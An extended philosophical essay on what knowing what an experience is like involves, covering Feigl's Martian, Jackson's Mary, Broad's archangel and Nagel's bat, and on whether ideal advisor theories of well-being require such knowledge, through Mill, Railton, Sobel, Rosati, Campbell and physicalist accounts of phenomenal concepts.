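# Phenomenal knowledge, the ability hypothesis and what an ideal value advisor must know

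## What does an experience teach that a description cannot?

Phenomenal knowledge is knowing what it is like to have an experience, such as how coffee tastes, how red looks or how it feels to lose a friend. People normally gain it by having the experience. Philosophers have argued for about a century over whether anyone could gain it in another way, and over what sort of knowledge it is. Most of that argument belongs to the philosophy of mind, because it bears on whether science could in principle describe everything there is. The argument also matters to value theory, the study of what is good and bad, because how good a life is seems to depend at least partly on how it feels to the person living it.

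### Feigl's Martian

In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1967, first published in 1958), Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian watching human beings commemorate the armistice that ended the First World War. The Martian's science is complete, so it can predict everything the people at the ceremony will do, including when they will fall silent, who will weep and what each of them will say. But it has no feelings of compassion or piety, and by stipulation it cannot imagine or share the mourners' feelings, because it has never had any like them. Feigl asked whether such a creature could know what is going on.

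Feigl credited the example to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, and probably had in mind a lecture that Eddington gave to the Quakers in 1929. In that lecture, *Science and the Unseen World* (Eddington 1929), a visitor from another planet studies the sounds of a great city on 11 November. The roar of the traffic stops for two minutes and then starts again. The visitor has seen something similar, when a total solar eclipse brought two minutes of darkness, and it looks for the causes. It traces the silence from the cars' brakes to the pedals, and then to the drivers' feet, muscles and nerves. Eddington doubted that physics alone could have predicted the silence, but he conceded the point for the sake of argument. He objected that the visitor could have the whole causal story and still be unaware that the silence had any significance.

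Eddington's visitor is ignorant of things any passer-by could have explained to it, such as that there was a war and that the crowd is remembering the dead. Feigl's Martian, however, can already predict the sentences the mourners would use to explain why they came, so talking to them would not obviously teach it whatever it lacks.

The Martian has third-person data, which means everything that an observer could record about a life without living it: behaviour, choices, spoken or written reports, and brain measurements. When a mourner says that she feels hollow, the Martian records a sentence that it had already predicted. But it does not grasp the phenomenal character of her experience, which is how the experience feels to her. Philosophers also call these felt qualities "qualia", and Feigl often called them "raw feels".

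Feigl thought that some people who lack an experience are better placed than the Martian. A psychiatrist who has never been through mania or deep melancholy may know a great deal about them, and can still get some idea of them by extrapolating from the milder ups and downs that all human beings have. Someone blind from birth has no milder version of colour to extrapolate from, and the Martian has no milder version of any human sentiment.

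Feigl thought that those who lack an experience miss little knowledge. He held that having a feeling is not yet knowledge of anything. Knowledge by acquaintance begins when a person can name the feeling correctly, which they can fail to do. So the Martian lacks the feelings and the ability to label them with the words people use, if it ever came to have them. Feigl thought it need not lack anything else. He maintained that a deaf and blind scientist with enough ingenuity and the right instruments could in principle work out all of natural and social science, including the psychology of seeing and hearing. In his view, experience helps people judge others more quickly because they can project familiar patterns from their own case, but these projections need checking like any other guess. A very extroverted psychologist trying to understand an extreme introvert will often have to reverse the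 first intuition completely.

### Mary's room

Frank Jackson's Mary, who appears in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), has attracted far more attention than Feigl's Martian. Mary is a brilliant scientist who specializes in the neurophysiology of vision, but she must investigate the world from a black-and-white room, through a black-and-white television monitor. Jackson asks readers to suppose that she acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky and use words like "red" and "blue". She learns, for instance, which combinations of wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this acts through the nervous system to make the vocal cords contract and the lungs expel air, so that a person says "The sky is blue".

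Then she leaves the room, or somebody gives her a colour television. Does she learn anything?

Jackson thought it obvious that Mary learns something about the world and about people's visual experience of it, so her earlier knowledge was incomplete. Yet she already had all the physical information. He concluded that there is more to know than the physical information, and that physicalism is false. Physicalism is the view that all facts, including facts about experience, are physical. Physicalists have resisted Jackson's reasoning, known as the knowledge argument, at nearly every step.

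"Physical" has a very wide sense here. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Mary's lessons cover completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the causal and functional facts that follow from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* adds the results of psychological experiments, so long as they aren't stated in terms of how the experiences feel. Teaching Mary more neuroscience therefore wouldn't answer Jackson. Real observers have only patchy third-person data about actual people, so if Mary is missing something with complete data, they presumably are too.

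Some readers have questioned whether Mary's monochrome room would work. The room would not by itself keep a normally sighted person from ever experiencing colour, and a person who grew up in one might be unable to see colours on leaving it. This matters little to the argument, since one can change the story so that Mary has monochrome vision from birth and later gains colour vision through a medical procedure. The first half of that version has a real counterpart in Knut Nordby, a psychologist who specialised in colour vision and was completely colour-blind.

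Most people share Jackson's intuition that Mary, in her room, would not know what it is like to see red. In a 2022 survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 82% of respondents agreed, and the result held across a range of demographic groups. This is decent evidence of what people find natural to say, but weaker evidence of what Mary would know. A few philosophers, including Daniel Dennett and Paul Churchland, think that someone who knew everything physical about colour vision could work out how colours look, and that the rest of us are bad at imagining how much that person would know.

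Jackson meant his point to apply to more than colour. Near the beginning of the paper, he wrote that no amount of information about a living brain would tell him about the hurtfulness of pains, the itchiness of itches, pangs of jealousy or the taste of a lemon. Pain and jealousy affect how well a life goes more directly than colour does, which is one reason the argument is of interest outside the philosophy of mind.

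Jackson also described a man called Fred, who sees a colour nobody else can see. Everyone else is in Mary's position. He thought scientists could examine Fred's eyes and brain for as long as they liked and still not know what the extra colour is like for him.

### The archangel and the bat

C. D. Broad told a similar story before Jackson, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). He imagined a mathematical archangel who can perceive the microscopic structure of atoms. If chemistry is at bottom mechanical, the archangel could deduce, without encountering a sample, almost everything about ammonia except its smell. The archangel could predict the changes in the lining of the nose and in the olfactory nerves, but not that the smell of ammonia would accompany them, unless he had smelled it himself or someone had told him.

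The last few words are a curious concession, because it is not clear what the archangel would learn from being told. He might learn that ammonia has a pungent smell without having any idea what that smell is. A few pages later Broad gave a reason to think that a description could not convey it. He argued that a person can conceive of a movement nobody has ever witnessed by specifying a direction and a velocity, but that someone who had never perceived an instance of sky-blue could not form the concept, however long they reflected on colour in general or on other shades they had seen. This is about as direct an answer to this section's question as the older literature has, but it depends on a claim about concepts that later philosophers have disputed in the case of intermediate shades.

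In the other famous case, from 1974, Thomas Nagel argued that even if we knew all the objective facts about a bat's sonar, we would not know what it is like to perceive with it, because observers of many different kinds can understand those facts, while the bat's experience is tied to the bat's point of view. He concluded that nobody yet understood how physicalism could be true, not that it was false.

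### What was Mary missing?

The phrase "knowing what it is like" covers two achievements that Mary happens to make at the same moment. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin separated them with a variant of the story. Her Marianna also grows up in black and white, but she first moves to a place full of arbitrarily coloured things, such as abstract paintings, red chairs and blue tables, with no bananas or pictures of the sky. Someone shows her a red, a blue, a green and a yellow slide, and she wonders which of them looks to her as the cloudless sky looks to other people. She may well guess the red one. Marianna now has phenomenal concepts of the colours, which are concepts of the experiences in terms of how they feel, but she doesn't learn which of these experiences other people have when they look at the sky until she goes outside.

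Knowing which experience someone is having matters as much for judging their life as knowing what that experience is like. A person may have felt both grief and relief and still misjudge which of them a neighbour is feeling.

Those who agree that Mary lacked something have given three main accounts of what it was:

- She lacked a fact, or at least some propositional knowledge (knowledge that something is the case), which on one popular physicalist version was a new way of knowing a fact that she already knew in scientific terms.
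- She lacked abilities: according to the ability hypothesis of David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow, knowing what an experience is like is being able to remember, imagine and recognise it, and involves no information at all.
- She lacked acquaintance, a direct awareness of the experience itself, which Earl Conee holds to be a kind of knowledge distinct both from knowing truths and from knowing how to do things.

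In 1982, Jackson held that Mary lacked a non-physical fact. He later concluded, in *Postscript on Qualia*, that the knowledge argument fails because the redness of our reds can in principle be deduced from enough information about the physical nature of our world, however strongly it may seem otherwise. Nemirow, Lewis and Conee were likewise defending physicalism, or showing how a physicalist could defend it. But a physicalist who admits that Mary gains something on leaving the room still has to say what it is.

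### The advisor

Suppose one of the mourners at Feigl's ceremony is a widow, and somebody asks the Martian whether going was good for her. The Martian can say that she wept, that her pulse slowed afterwards, that she will tell her sister she is glad she went, and that she will go again next year. It may also be able to say what she would have chosen had she known beforehand exactly how the morning would go. It is much harder to settle whether the Martian can say how good the morning was for her, or can only list facts from which somebody else might judge.

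Philosophers of value also imagine a perfectly informed observer, whom they call an ideal advisor. This is a hypothetical, fully informed and rational version of a person, or in some versions a separate judge of lives, whose wishes for that person determine or reveal what is good for them. The idea is associated with full-information accounts of well-being, which hold that a person's good is what they would want for themselves if they were fully informed.

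Whether someone must know what a life is like to judge how good it is depends largely on what "fully informed" covers. If Mary lacked a fact, then an advisor in her position lacks information and so is not fully informed. If she lacked only an ability, or only acquaintance with the experience, such an advisor might have all the information there is, and we would need a further reason to think their judgement of the life was any worse as a result.

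## Why would an ideal advisor need to know what lives are like?

The requirement began as a rule for settling disputes about pleasure. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are better than others in kind, not only in amount. To tell which, he proposed asking competent judges, meaning people who have known both pleasures. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and would not trade it for any quantity of the other, it is the higher pleasure. A fool may disagree with Socrates about which of them has the better life, but Mill discounted the fool's opinion because the fool knows only his own side of the question.

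Mill also required his judges to have remained equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. He had noticed that many people start out enthusiastic about the nobler pleasures and then lose the capacity for them through lack of use, and he did not count their later preference for easier pleasures as evidence against his ranking. This second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because living one kind of life can make a person unable to appreciate another. Most of the later objections arise from this difficulty.

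Mill was ranking pleasures, but his successors applied the test to everything that might matter in a life. According to Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), the root idea is that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then that option does more for the person's well-being, whatever other properties the two have. On the theories Sobel calls subjective, the preference is what makes the option good for the person. So if the advisor is badly placed to form a preference, the theory itself gives the wrong answer about the person's good, or none.

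### From Sidgwick to Railton

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), considered defining the desirable as what someone would desire if they had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what it would be like to attain it. Unlike Mill's judges, Sidgwick's chooser doesn't need to have lived through the thing, but must foresee how it will feel as well as what will happen.

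Richard Brandt turned this into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Velleman (1988), who criticizes Brandt's definition of "good", compares the procedure to a course of therapy. The patient repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the information that could affect their desires through its content, drawing on the science of the day, facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. The desires they would have after this treatment are the rational ones, and Brandt proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire" in this sense.

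Peter Railton's definition, from 1986, is the one that critics have most often discussed. In it a person's good is what he would want himself to want, or to pursue, if he contemplated his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of errors in thinking. It works in four steps:

1. Take an actual person, A, at a particular time.
2. Imagine an idealized version of that person, A+, who knows all the facts and laws of nature, including A's history, body and psychology and every course of life open to A.
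3. Suppose that A+ has this knowledge vividly, makes no cognitive errors, and never fails in instrumental rationality, which is taking the means to one's own ends.
4. Ask what A+, thinking about A's situation, would want A to want.

The last step asks what A+ wants for A because A+ may not want the same things for themselves. A LessWrong post by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It may be good for them to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would have no wish to look it up, because they would already know. The definition therefore makes A+ an advisor, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, named theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

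### Why a list of facts seemed insufficient

A single plain fact is often enough to correct a desire. Loeb (1995) begins *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* with such cases. A thirsty man stops wanting a drink when he learns that it is poison, and somebody who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Neither needs to imagine anything in detail.

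A smoker can recite the statistics on lung cancer and be unmoved by them, but might quit after a week on a cancer ward. Brandt's demand for vividness and repetition deals with people like this, who have the relevant information but don't respond to it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) describes a different problem. You could have complete information about two films, and understand all of it, and still not know what effect each would have on you. Shemmer thinks that only someone who experiences the films could know that. He therefore includes, in the strongest version of the theory, a condition that the informed self has experienced all the possible lives available to the person.

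These are two different shortcomings, although "vividly informed" sounds as if it covers both. The smoker has the information but needs to grasp it more vividly. Someone like Mary in her black-and-white room has all the scientific information, and making it more vivid wouldn't obviously help her. She could rehearse the neuroscience of red as often and as intensely as she liked without finding out what red looks like. Brandt's patient uses only publicly accessible evidence, so the patient seems to be in Mary's position for any experience they haven't had. Sidgwick's emotional forecast and Shemmer's condition require more than Brandt's procedure can supply.

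Velleman objected to the vividness condition itself. The same facts can be represented vividly in different ways, and these may move us differently. For instance, a patient considering an operation with a one-in-ten death rate might picture one patient's funeral or nine patients' homecomings. Both pictures are vivid and fit the statistic, but the first might put the patient off and the second might be reassuring. If a person's good is whatever they would want after representing the facts vividly, and different vivid representations would lead them to want different things, the definition doesn't pick out one good.

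Loeb raised a similar problem about repetition. An advisor's reaction to an option can change with how often they go over it, since repetition can leave us bored, bitter or indifferent. The idea of being informed doesn't determine how many repetitions are correct.

Velleman also objected that no actual person can know everything, so we would have to alter a person's psychology a great deal to make this possible. Many different alterations "would do the trick", and each might produce an advisor with different wishes. We could stipulate one, but this would be arbitrary unless we had a reason to prefer it.

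One could answer the objection about vividness by choosing the representation that best conveys what the option would be like for the person who took it. Pictures of funerals and homecomings would then be only better or worse substitutes for an accurate impression of the experience. This reply is attractive, but it requires an advisor who has such an impression of every life open to the person, so its defender should explain how anyone could get one.

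### Reports, serial lives and amnesia

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that there is no satisfactory way, and called the whole approach "unworkable". This is the same Sobel who defended idealized desires fifteen years later. His argument has two premises, as crazy88 and the co-author summarize it. Some lives are such that nobody can evaluate them without experiencing them. And experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another in an unbiased way. Given these premises, one can arrange the options as a decision tree:

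- The advisor does not live the lives, and judges them from reports.
- The advisor lives the lives and remembers each while living the next, which Sobel called the "serial" version.
- The advisor lives the lives, but forgets the earlier ones before each new one and recovers all the memories at the end, which he called the "amnesia" version.

The first premise rules out the reports. A report of a life uses words for experiences, and these words may convey little to an advisor who has had nothing similar. Feigl's Martian, which could predict every word the mourners would say, is in roughly this position. But the premise is much stronger than the claim that Mary learns something when she leaves her room. Mary might learn what red looks like without learning anything she needed to judge how good a sighted life is. Sobel needs at least some lives to contain experiences that a report cannot convey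 and that affect how good those lives are. Anyone who denies this can reject his argument at the first branch.

The serial version fails because of the second premise. Sobel's example is a first kiss. The advisor has to know what each of a person's possible first kisses would be like, but she can have only one of them as a first kiss. By the tenth life, she has kissed many people and can no longer experience the event as someone who had never kissed anybody would. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, a master's thesis that defends a version of the idea, gives a similar case. If all of a person's possible lives include the year 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination will shock the advisor only the first time. Changing the order of the lives only changes which of them she gets right.

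The amnesia version removes this problem by wiping the advisor's memory before each life. Campbell compares this to a dream, which the dreamer takes for reality while it lasts but afterwards remembers clearly and can tell apart from waking life. Sobel's main objection is that when the memories return, the advisor suddenly recalls each life alongside hundreds of others, which puts her in a very different position from the person who lived it. For example, an advisor who has lived one devout life and forty sceptical ones may remember feeling that prayer was the centre of the devout life, yet be unable to see that life as she saw it then. Her evaluation would then reflect how the life appears to someone with an extraordinary set of memories, and it isn't clear why that should have authority over how it appeared from within.

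Sobel also suggested that the process might drive the advisor insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, just as we stipulated that she makes no mistakes in reasoning. But an advisor who could stay sane through all this may have to be so unlike the original person that we can no longer learn much about that person's good from her wishes.

Two more of Sobel's objections apply even to an advisor who comes through the process unharmed. First, having experienced much better lives, the advisor might see the actual person as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. The advisor would be reacting to the contrast between the lives, and could be wrong about a life that is quite good in itself. The second objection is that there are "too many voices". People's values change with age, so the advisor we get by idealizing Susan at 20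 may disagree with the one we get by idealizing her at 50. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them requires a way to trade one's wishes off against another's. Crazy88 and the co-author, who are interested in a proposal to derive an AI system's goals from people's idealized wishes, suggest that the different versions could vote and bargain. They admit that this may not be an adequate account of a person's good, and that none of the versions would have the experience to compare their own life with all the others.

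### Does the changed advisor still speak for the person?

Rosati, whose paper appeared a few months after Sobel's, starts from an ideal that many people share, a "birds-eye point of view" covering every point of view we would have if we led each of our possible lives. She argues first that the verdicts of someone at this standpoint might have no authority over us, and then that the standpoint is incoherent.

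Norlin (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of her article, illustrates the first argument with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully what this does to the friends, her advisor must be able to empathize with them. The advisor may then want her to stop. But if she has no empathy herself, it is unclear why the advisor's wish should move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of himself would like him to order the chocolate pie.

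Rosati's argument depends on internalism about a person's good, which is roughly the view that something can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it. Philosophers who reject internalism can therefore reject her conclusion. Sarch (2010) examined five arguments Rosati gave for internalism and concluded that none succeeds. Rosati is also not certain how much her objection proves. According to Shemmer, she allows that the advisor could have authority as long as the informed standpoint addresses the concerns that led us to look for such a standpoint.

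Another reply accepts internalism and tries to show that an advisor can satisfy it. In his later paper, Sobel points out that we don't usually feel alienated from advice just because we lack the desire it appeals to. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and a parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. If you would love pineapple once you tasted it, then pineapple suits you, even if you don't want it today. This seems right, but it works best where the new information engages tastes and feelings that the person already has. In the case of the tactless friend, the advisor has a capacity for empathy that the person lacks, and learning what the advisor learned wouldn't give her the same desires unless it also changed her character.

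Beaulieu (1997) responded to a related complaint from Rosati, who held that full-information accounts cannot deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with their present motivations, which may conflict with their ideals. Beaulieu suggested counting a person's ideals among their motivations. A person without empathy would then have a reason to listen to an empathetic advisor if she wished she had empathy, but not if she were content as she is.

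Rosati's second argument is about whether any one personality could judge every life. Comparing lives is unlike comparing ice creams, because eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change the taster into a different kind of person. In Norlin's example, somebody has to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, and by choosing will either develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person would already have to be a particular sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so adaptable that it might have no settled character left to prefer one to the other. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible. That is a fair criticism, but anyone who defines a person's good by this advisor's wishes should probably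 give some account of its character.

Shemmer asks on what basis A+ forms wishes about what A should want, a difficulty that would remain even if the advisor were coherent. If A+ wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A, we would suspect A+ of a perverse wish to see A suffer rather than conclude that hard work is good for A. We could require the advisor to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory was supposed to define.

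Loeb traced the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions that they combine. The internalist intuition is that a person's good must have some connection with what can motivate them, and the epistemic intuition is that we make progress when better information changes our motives. These are not in tension in the case of the poisoned drink, but they come into tension as we add information, because an advisor who has lived thousands of lives knows more than A and also resembles A less. Brandt kept his patient closer to the actual person by limiting the information to the science of the day, but Loeb objected that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they happen to live.

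### Judging only how lives feel

Campbell tries to save the amnesia version by asking the advisor an easier question. She now says only how satisfying each life feels to the person living it, meaning how good or bad it feels on the whole, and not which life she wants the person to have. Campbell calls this phenomenal well-being and presents it as one restricted part of well-being. He needs the restriction because the most satisfying life open to somebody might be that of a serial killer, and most advisors would not want that life for them.

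The advisor lives the lives with amnesia, as often as she likes, and can accurately recall how each moment felt at the time, regardless of how she reassessed it later. She then compares the lives two at a time. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins and none for each it loses. If she still can't tell two lives apart after repeated exposure, they count as "roughly equal" and each gets one point.

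The points deal with cases where two lives each seem roughly equal to a third but not to each other. Suppose life X is a little more satisfying than Y, and Y a little more than Z. The advisor can't tell which of X and Y is more satisfying, or which of Y and Z, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. X then gets three points, Y two and Z one, which gives the true order. Campbell accepts that the advisor's individual judgements are imprecise, but argues that the resulting ranking should still be accurate.

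The scoring assumes that the advisor finds all pairs about equally hard to compare. Suppose instead that Y and Z are similar lives, so she can easily tell that Y is better than Z, while X is so different that she can't tell whether it is better or worse than either. X then gets two points, Y three and Z one, so Y ranks first even if X is the most satisfying. Campbell grants that very different experiences can be hard to compare, but takes this to show only that they are close in satisfaction. If he is wrong, the method will tend to misrank the most unusual lives, which are also the ones the advisor was supposed to help with.

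The narrower question avoids several of the objections. If there is a fact about how satisfying a life is, advisors idealized from Susan at 20 and at 50 should agree about it, and so should advisors idealized by different methods, which answers Velleman's worry about indeterminacy. Boredom isn't a problem either, because an advisor with amnesia would experience each repetition as if it were the first. And anybody who could enter a life in this way would be as competent to judge it as the person who lived it, so the advisor no longer needs to be a version of that person. But all of this depends on there being a fact about satisfaction. Campbell concedes that if there is none, the problem of too many voices comes back, and he doesn't know of an adequate solution.

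*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* also abandons the idea that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for them. It instead evaluates a life by how the person feels about it while leading it. This avoids having to choose among the preferences of different possible selves, but a judge comparing the lives still has to find out how the person would feel in each.

### Asking less of the advisor

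A theory could also drop the demand for full information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which the advisor knows everything about the options. If "full information" meant everything that the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the resulting theory. This advisor would be recognizably the same person and wouldn't have to become a chameleon. But the theory would offer less guidance on lives very unlike the person's own, because the advisor wouldn't know what they are like.

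Murphy (1999) defends a simple desire-fulfilment theory, on which a person's good depends on their actual desires and a hypothetical advisor has no role. He observes that Sobel's and Rosati's objections would refute all desire theories only if such theories had to include a full-information condition. A theory with a more modest condition, or none, may escape them. He compares the objections with a familiar complaint that the people in John Rawls's original position, who choose principles of justice without knowing who they are, are too abstract to choose anything. Sobel similarly wrote that the limitations we idealize away "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

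The simple theory requires the least knowledge of these theories from anyone judging a life. The judge only has to find out what the person wants and whether they got it. Perhaps an outsider could do this with good third-person data and no idea of how the life feels. But the theory then has to explain mistaken desires in some other way. Sobel describes Donald Hubin's attempt, which counts only what people actually want for their own sake. A woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, but would be miserable if she did, presumably never wanted the marriage for its own sake. It is harder to explain why someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no interest in it would still benefit from eating it if they would love it. A defender could say that they already want pleasant tastes in general, but to know that pineapple would satisfy this want, we need to know how it would taste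 to them.

Sobel later defended idealization against David Enoch, who had asked why a theory that bases a person's good on their desires should idealize those desires at all, unless it is trying to match some independent standard of what is good. Sobel answered that a desire formed without an accurate idea of an option is, in a sense, a desire for what the person falsely imagines the option to be, rather than for the option itself. Idealization gives the person an accurate forecast, so that their desire responds to what the option is really like. He compared this to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best, in which the tester has them cleanse their palate between flavours and changes the order of the samples. The tester can see why these precautions are sensible without having decided in advance which flavour should win.

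This explains why the advisor must know what lives are like, and also why the advisor may not need to know much else. Sobel points out that David Lewis required only that the idealized person have completely accurate powers of imagination, not knowledge of every true proposition. But Sobel doesn't withdraw his 1994 objections. He says an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot promise a perfect forecast, and he lists the problem of the first kisses among the serious remaining difficulties, although he still thinks informed-desire theories are the most plausible available. His defence also depends on there being a non-evaluative fact about what each option would be like, which the advisor can grasp clearly. He says these facts include an accurate impression of how the option would feel, but on the ability hypothesis, having that impression does not consist in knowing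 any fact.

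## Is knowing what an experience is like knowledge of a fact?

Many philosophers agree that Mary learns something when she sees red but deny that she learns a new fact. If they are right, her case is not the good evidence it seems to be for the facts that Sobel's defence needs. Their reasons also affect what we should say about an advisor in her position.

### Two versions of the knowledge argument

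Jackson's original paper obscures the issue because he wrote about "physical information". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terence Horgan noticed in 1984 that this phrase has two meanings. It may mean whatever a complete physical theory states or implies, or it may mean information that concerns only physical things and properties, whatever terms one uses to express it. There are therefore two arguments. The weaker version is about knowledge:

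1. Before her release, Mary has complete physical knowledge about human colour vision.
2. There is some kind of knowledge about human colour vision that she does not have.
3. So there is a kind of knowledge about human colour vision that is not physical knowledge.

The stronger version is about facts:

1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
2. There are some facts about human colour vision that she does not know.
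3. So there are non-physical facts about human colour vision.

A physicalist has to reject the conclusion of the stronger version of the knowledge argument, but can accept the conclusion of the weaker version, which concerns only the ways in which people know things. Jackson meant the stronger version, and by 1986 he was stating the argument in terms of facts.

The weaker version does not establish the stronger. Suppose John is in Amsterdam but believes that he is in Venice. He may still know that John is in Amsterdam, if he has forgotten that he is John. When he realizes "I am in Amsterdam", he learns something useful, since he can stop looking for places in Venice. But many philosophers would say that he has not discovered any further fact about where people are. His new belief is true because John is in Amsterdam, and he already knew that fact in another way. So new knowledge does not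 entail a new fact, and Jackson needs some further reason to think that Mary isn't like John.

A few physicalists reject an earlier step in the argument, denying that complete physical knowledge would give Mary all the physical facts. Owen Flanagan distinguishes the claim that everything is physical from the claim that the languages of the physical sciences can express everything physical, and thinks Mary's case may refute only the second claim. On this view, it is hard to say what makes an inexpressible fact physical. Moran proposed in 2023 that a fact is physical in a broad sense if it holds wholly because of the facts that fundamental physics describes, but critics dispute whether this is enough to make it physical.

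### The dualist view

A dualist accepts the stronger version. On this view, red experiences have a nonphysical felt quality, and Mary learns that people who look at ripe tomatoes have experiences with this quality.

To explain why Mary differs from John, dualists usually say that the nature of a feeling is not hidden from the person who has it. People knew water long before chemists found out what it was, because its look and taste don't reveal its nature. But dualists say that someone who attends to a pain already understands what it is for an experience to feel like that. *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (Chalmers 2003) introduced the term "pure phenomenal concepts" for concepts that pick out an experience directly by how it feels. If such concepts also reveal the nature of the experience, the knowledge argument succeeds. Mary learns the nature of red experiences when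 she leaves the room, but she already knew everything about their physical nature, so their nature is not wholly physical. Philip Goff, who argues in this way, concedes that the knowledge argument does not refute physicalism without the premise that these concepts reveal an experience's nature. A physicalist can deny that premise, since we might seem to grasp the whole nature of a pain while grasping only part of it.

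Dualists also have trouble explaining how Mary could know about her new experience. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, non-physical qualities seem to have nothing left to cause. Mary would then say "so that's red" whether or not her experience had the quality. Yet knowing that she is having a red experience seems to require that its redness help produce her belief. Jackson had accepted that qualia have no effects, but by 1995 this problem had convinced him that his own argument was flawed. Other dualists reply that non-physical qualities may have effects, or that people can know their own experiences without the experiences causing the knowledge.

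### Old facts under new concepts

Most physicalists who think that Mary gains factual knowledge treat her like John. They hold that the felt quality of a red experience is a physical property that Mary has read all about, and that when she leaves the room she starts to think of it using a new concept. On this view, her new belief is true because of a fact she had known for years in neuroscientific terms.

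A recent defence, *Is the Knowledge Argument a Frege Puzzle?* (Sassarini 2025), compares Mary to Jane, who knows that Hesperus is the brightest planet in the evening but does not yet know that Hesperus is Phosphorus, the brightest planet in the morning. Both names refer to Venus. In the room, Mary uses the name "ph-red" for the physical property that is the felt quality of red experiences. Then somebody shows her a red object without telling her its colour, and she coins the word "wow" for how it looks. Later she hears that wow is ph-red.

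Whether Mary or Jane learns anything new depends on what it means to say that someone knows something. Followers of Gottlob Frege think that two sentences can describe the same fact but express different propositions, so on their view both women learn a new proposition. Contextualists think that there is only one proposition, but that we can say someone knows it only if she thinks of it in the way that matters in the context. Nathan Salmon and Timothy Williamson reject both accounts and conclude that Jane knew all along that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If we treat Mary in the same way, she already knew in her room that red experiences are wow. Sassarini concludes from the parallel that our sense that Mary learns something needn't come from anything special about consciousness.

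This seems right about the moment when Mary hears that wow is ph-red, but less obviously right about the moment when she first says "wow", which Sassarini admits appears to have nothing to do with language. To explain that moment, physicalists need an account of the concept she acquires.

A phenomenal concept, on the usual physicalist account, has two peculiarities. You can acquire it only by having the experience, or perhaps a similar one, and no amount of reasoning takes you from scientific concepts to it or back. Howell, in *The Knowledge Argument and the Implications of Phenomenal Knowledge*, explains why the second peculiarity is necessary. If we somehow gave Mary the concept while she was still in her room, she still could not work out from her neuroscience that brains in a certain state have experiences of that kind. Physicalists have suggested several mechanisms that might produce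 a concept like this:

- Brian Loar thought that having the concept is being able to recognize the experience when you have it. The experience triggers the concept without your having to identify it by some other feature.
- David Papineau, in his earlier work, and Katalin Balog compare the concept to quotation. We can put a word between quotation marks to talk about that word, and in a similar way we use an experience, or an imagined copy of it, to think about experiences of its kind.
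- John Perry compares Mary's new thought to thoughts such as "today is Sunday". When she sees the sky, she thinks "so having blue experiences is like *this*", and "this" refers to a physical property of the experience she is having.

If any of these is right, a physicalist can predict Mary's situation. She lacks the concept because she has never had the experience, and science can explain why the concept requires the experience. The theory also explains why dualism is tempting. Because our scientific and phenomenal concepts are not connected in thought, we seem able to imagine all the physical facts holding without the feeling, although that is impossible.

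### Does the new concept bring in a new property?

The main objection is that a new way of thinking about a thing normally depends on a further property of that thing. Jane can think of Venus in two ways because Venus is visible in the morning and in the evening. If Mary thinks of a brain property in two ways, she should likewise pick it out by two properties, and the one she uses in her new way of thinking appears to be how the experience feels. The physicalist would then still be left with the non-physical quality they wanted to avoid, now as a property of the brain property.

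Howell illustrates the point with Lois Lane, who knows that Superman can fly and then learns that Clark Kent can. Philosophers often describe this as learning an old fact in a new guise, but she also learns many new facts, such as that Clark carries spandex in his briefcase. Defenders of the knowledge argument generalize from such cases that anyone who learns an old fact in a new guise must have been ignorant of some other fact or made a mistake in reasoning. Since Mary knows all the physical facts and reasons perfectly, they conclude that the fact she was ignorant of must be non-physical.

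I think John is a problem for the generalization, because he may already know everything that a third party could tell him about John. However, he isn't a very good model for Mary. Once John knows who he is, he has nothing left to find out, whereas reminding Mary who and where she is would not help her.

Loar replies that the comparison with Venus fails because a phenomenal concept refers to its property without using any further property. Joseph Levine objects that a concept merely triggered by an experience, as a smoke alarm is triggered by smoke, does not capture the way the feeling is present to us when we think about it.

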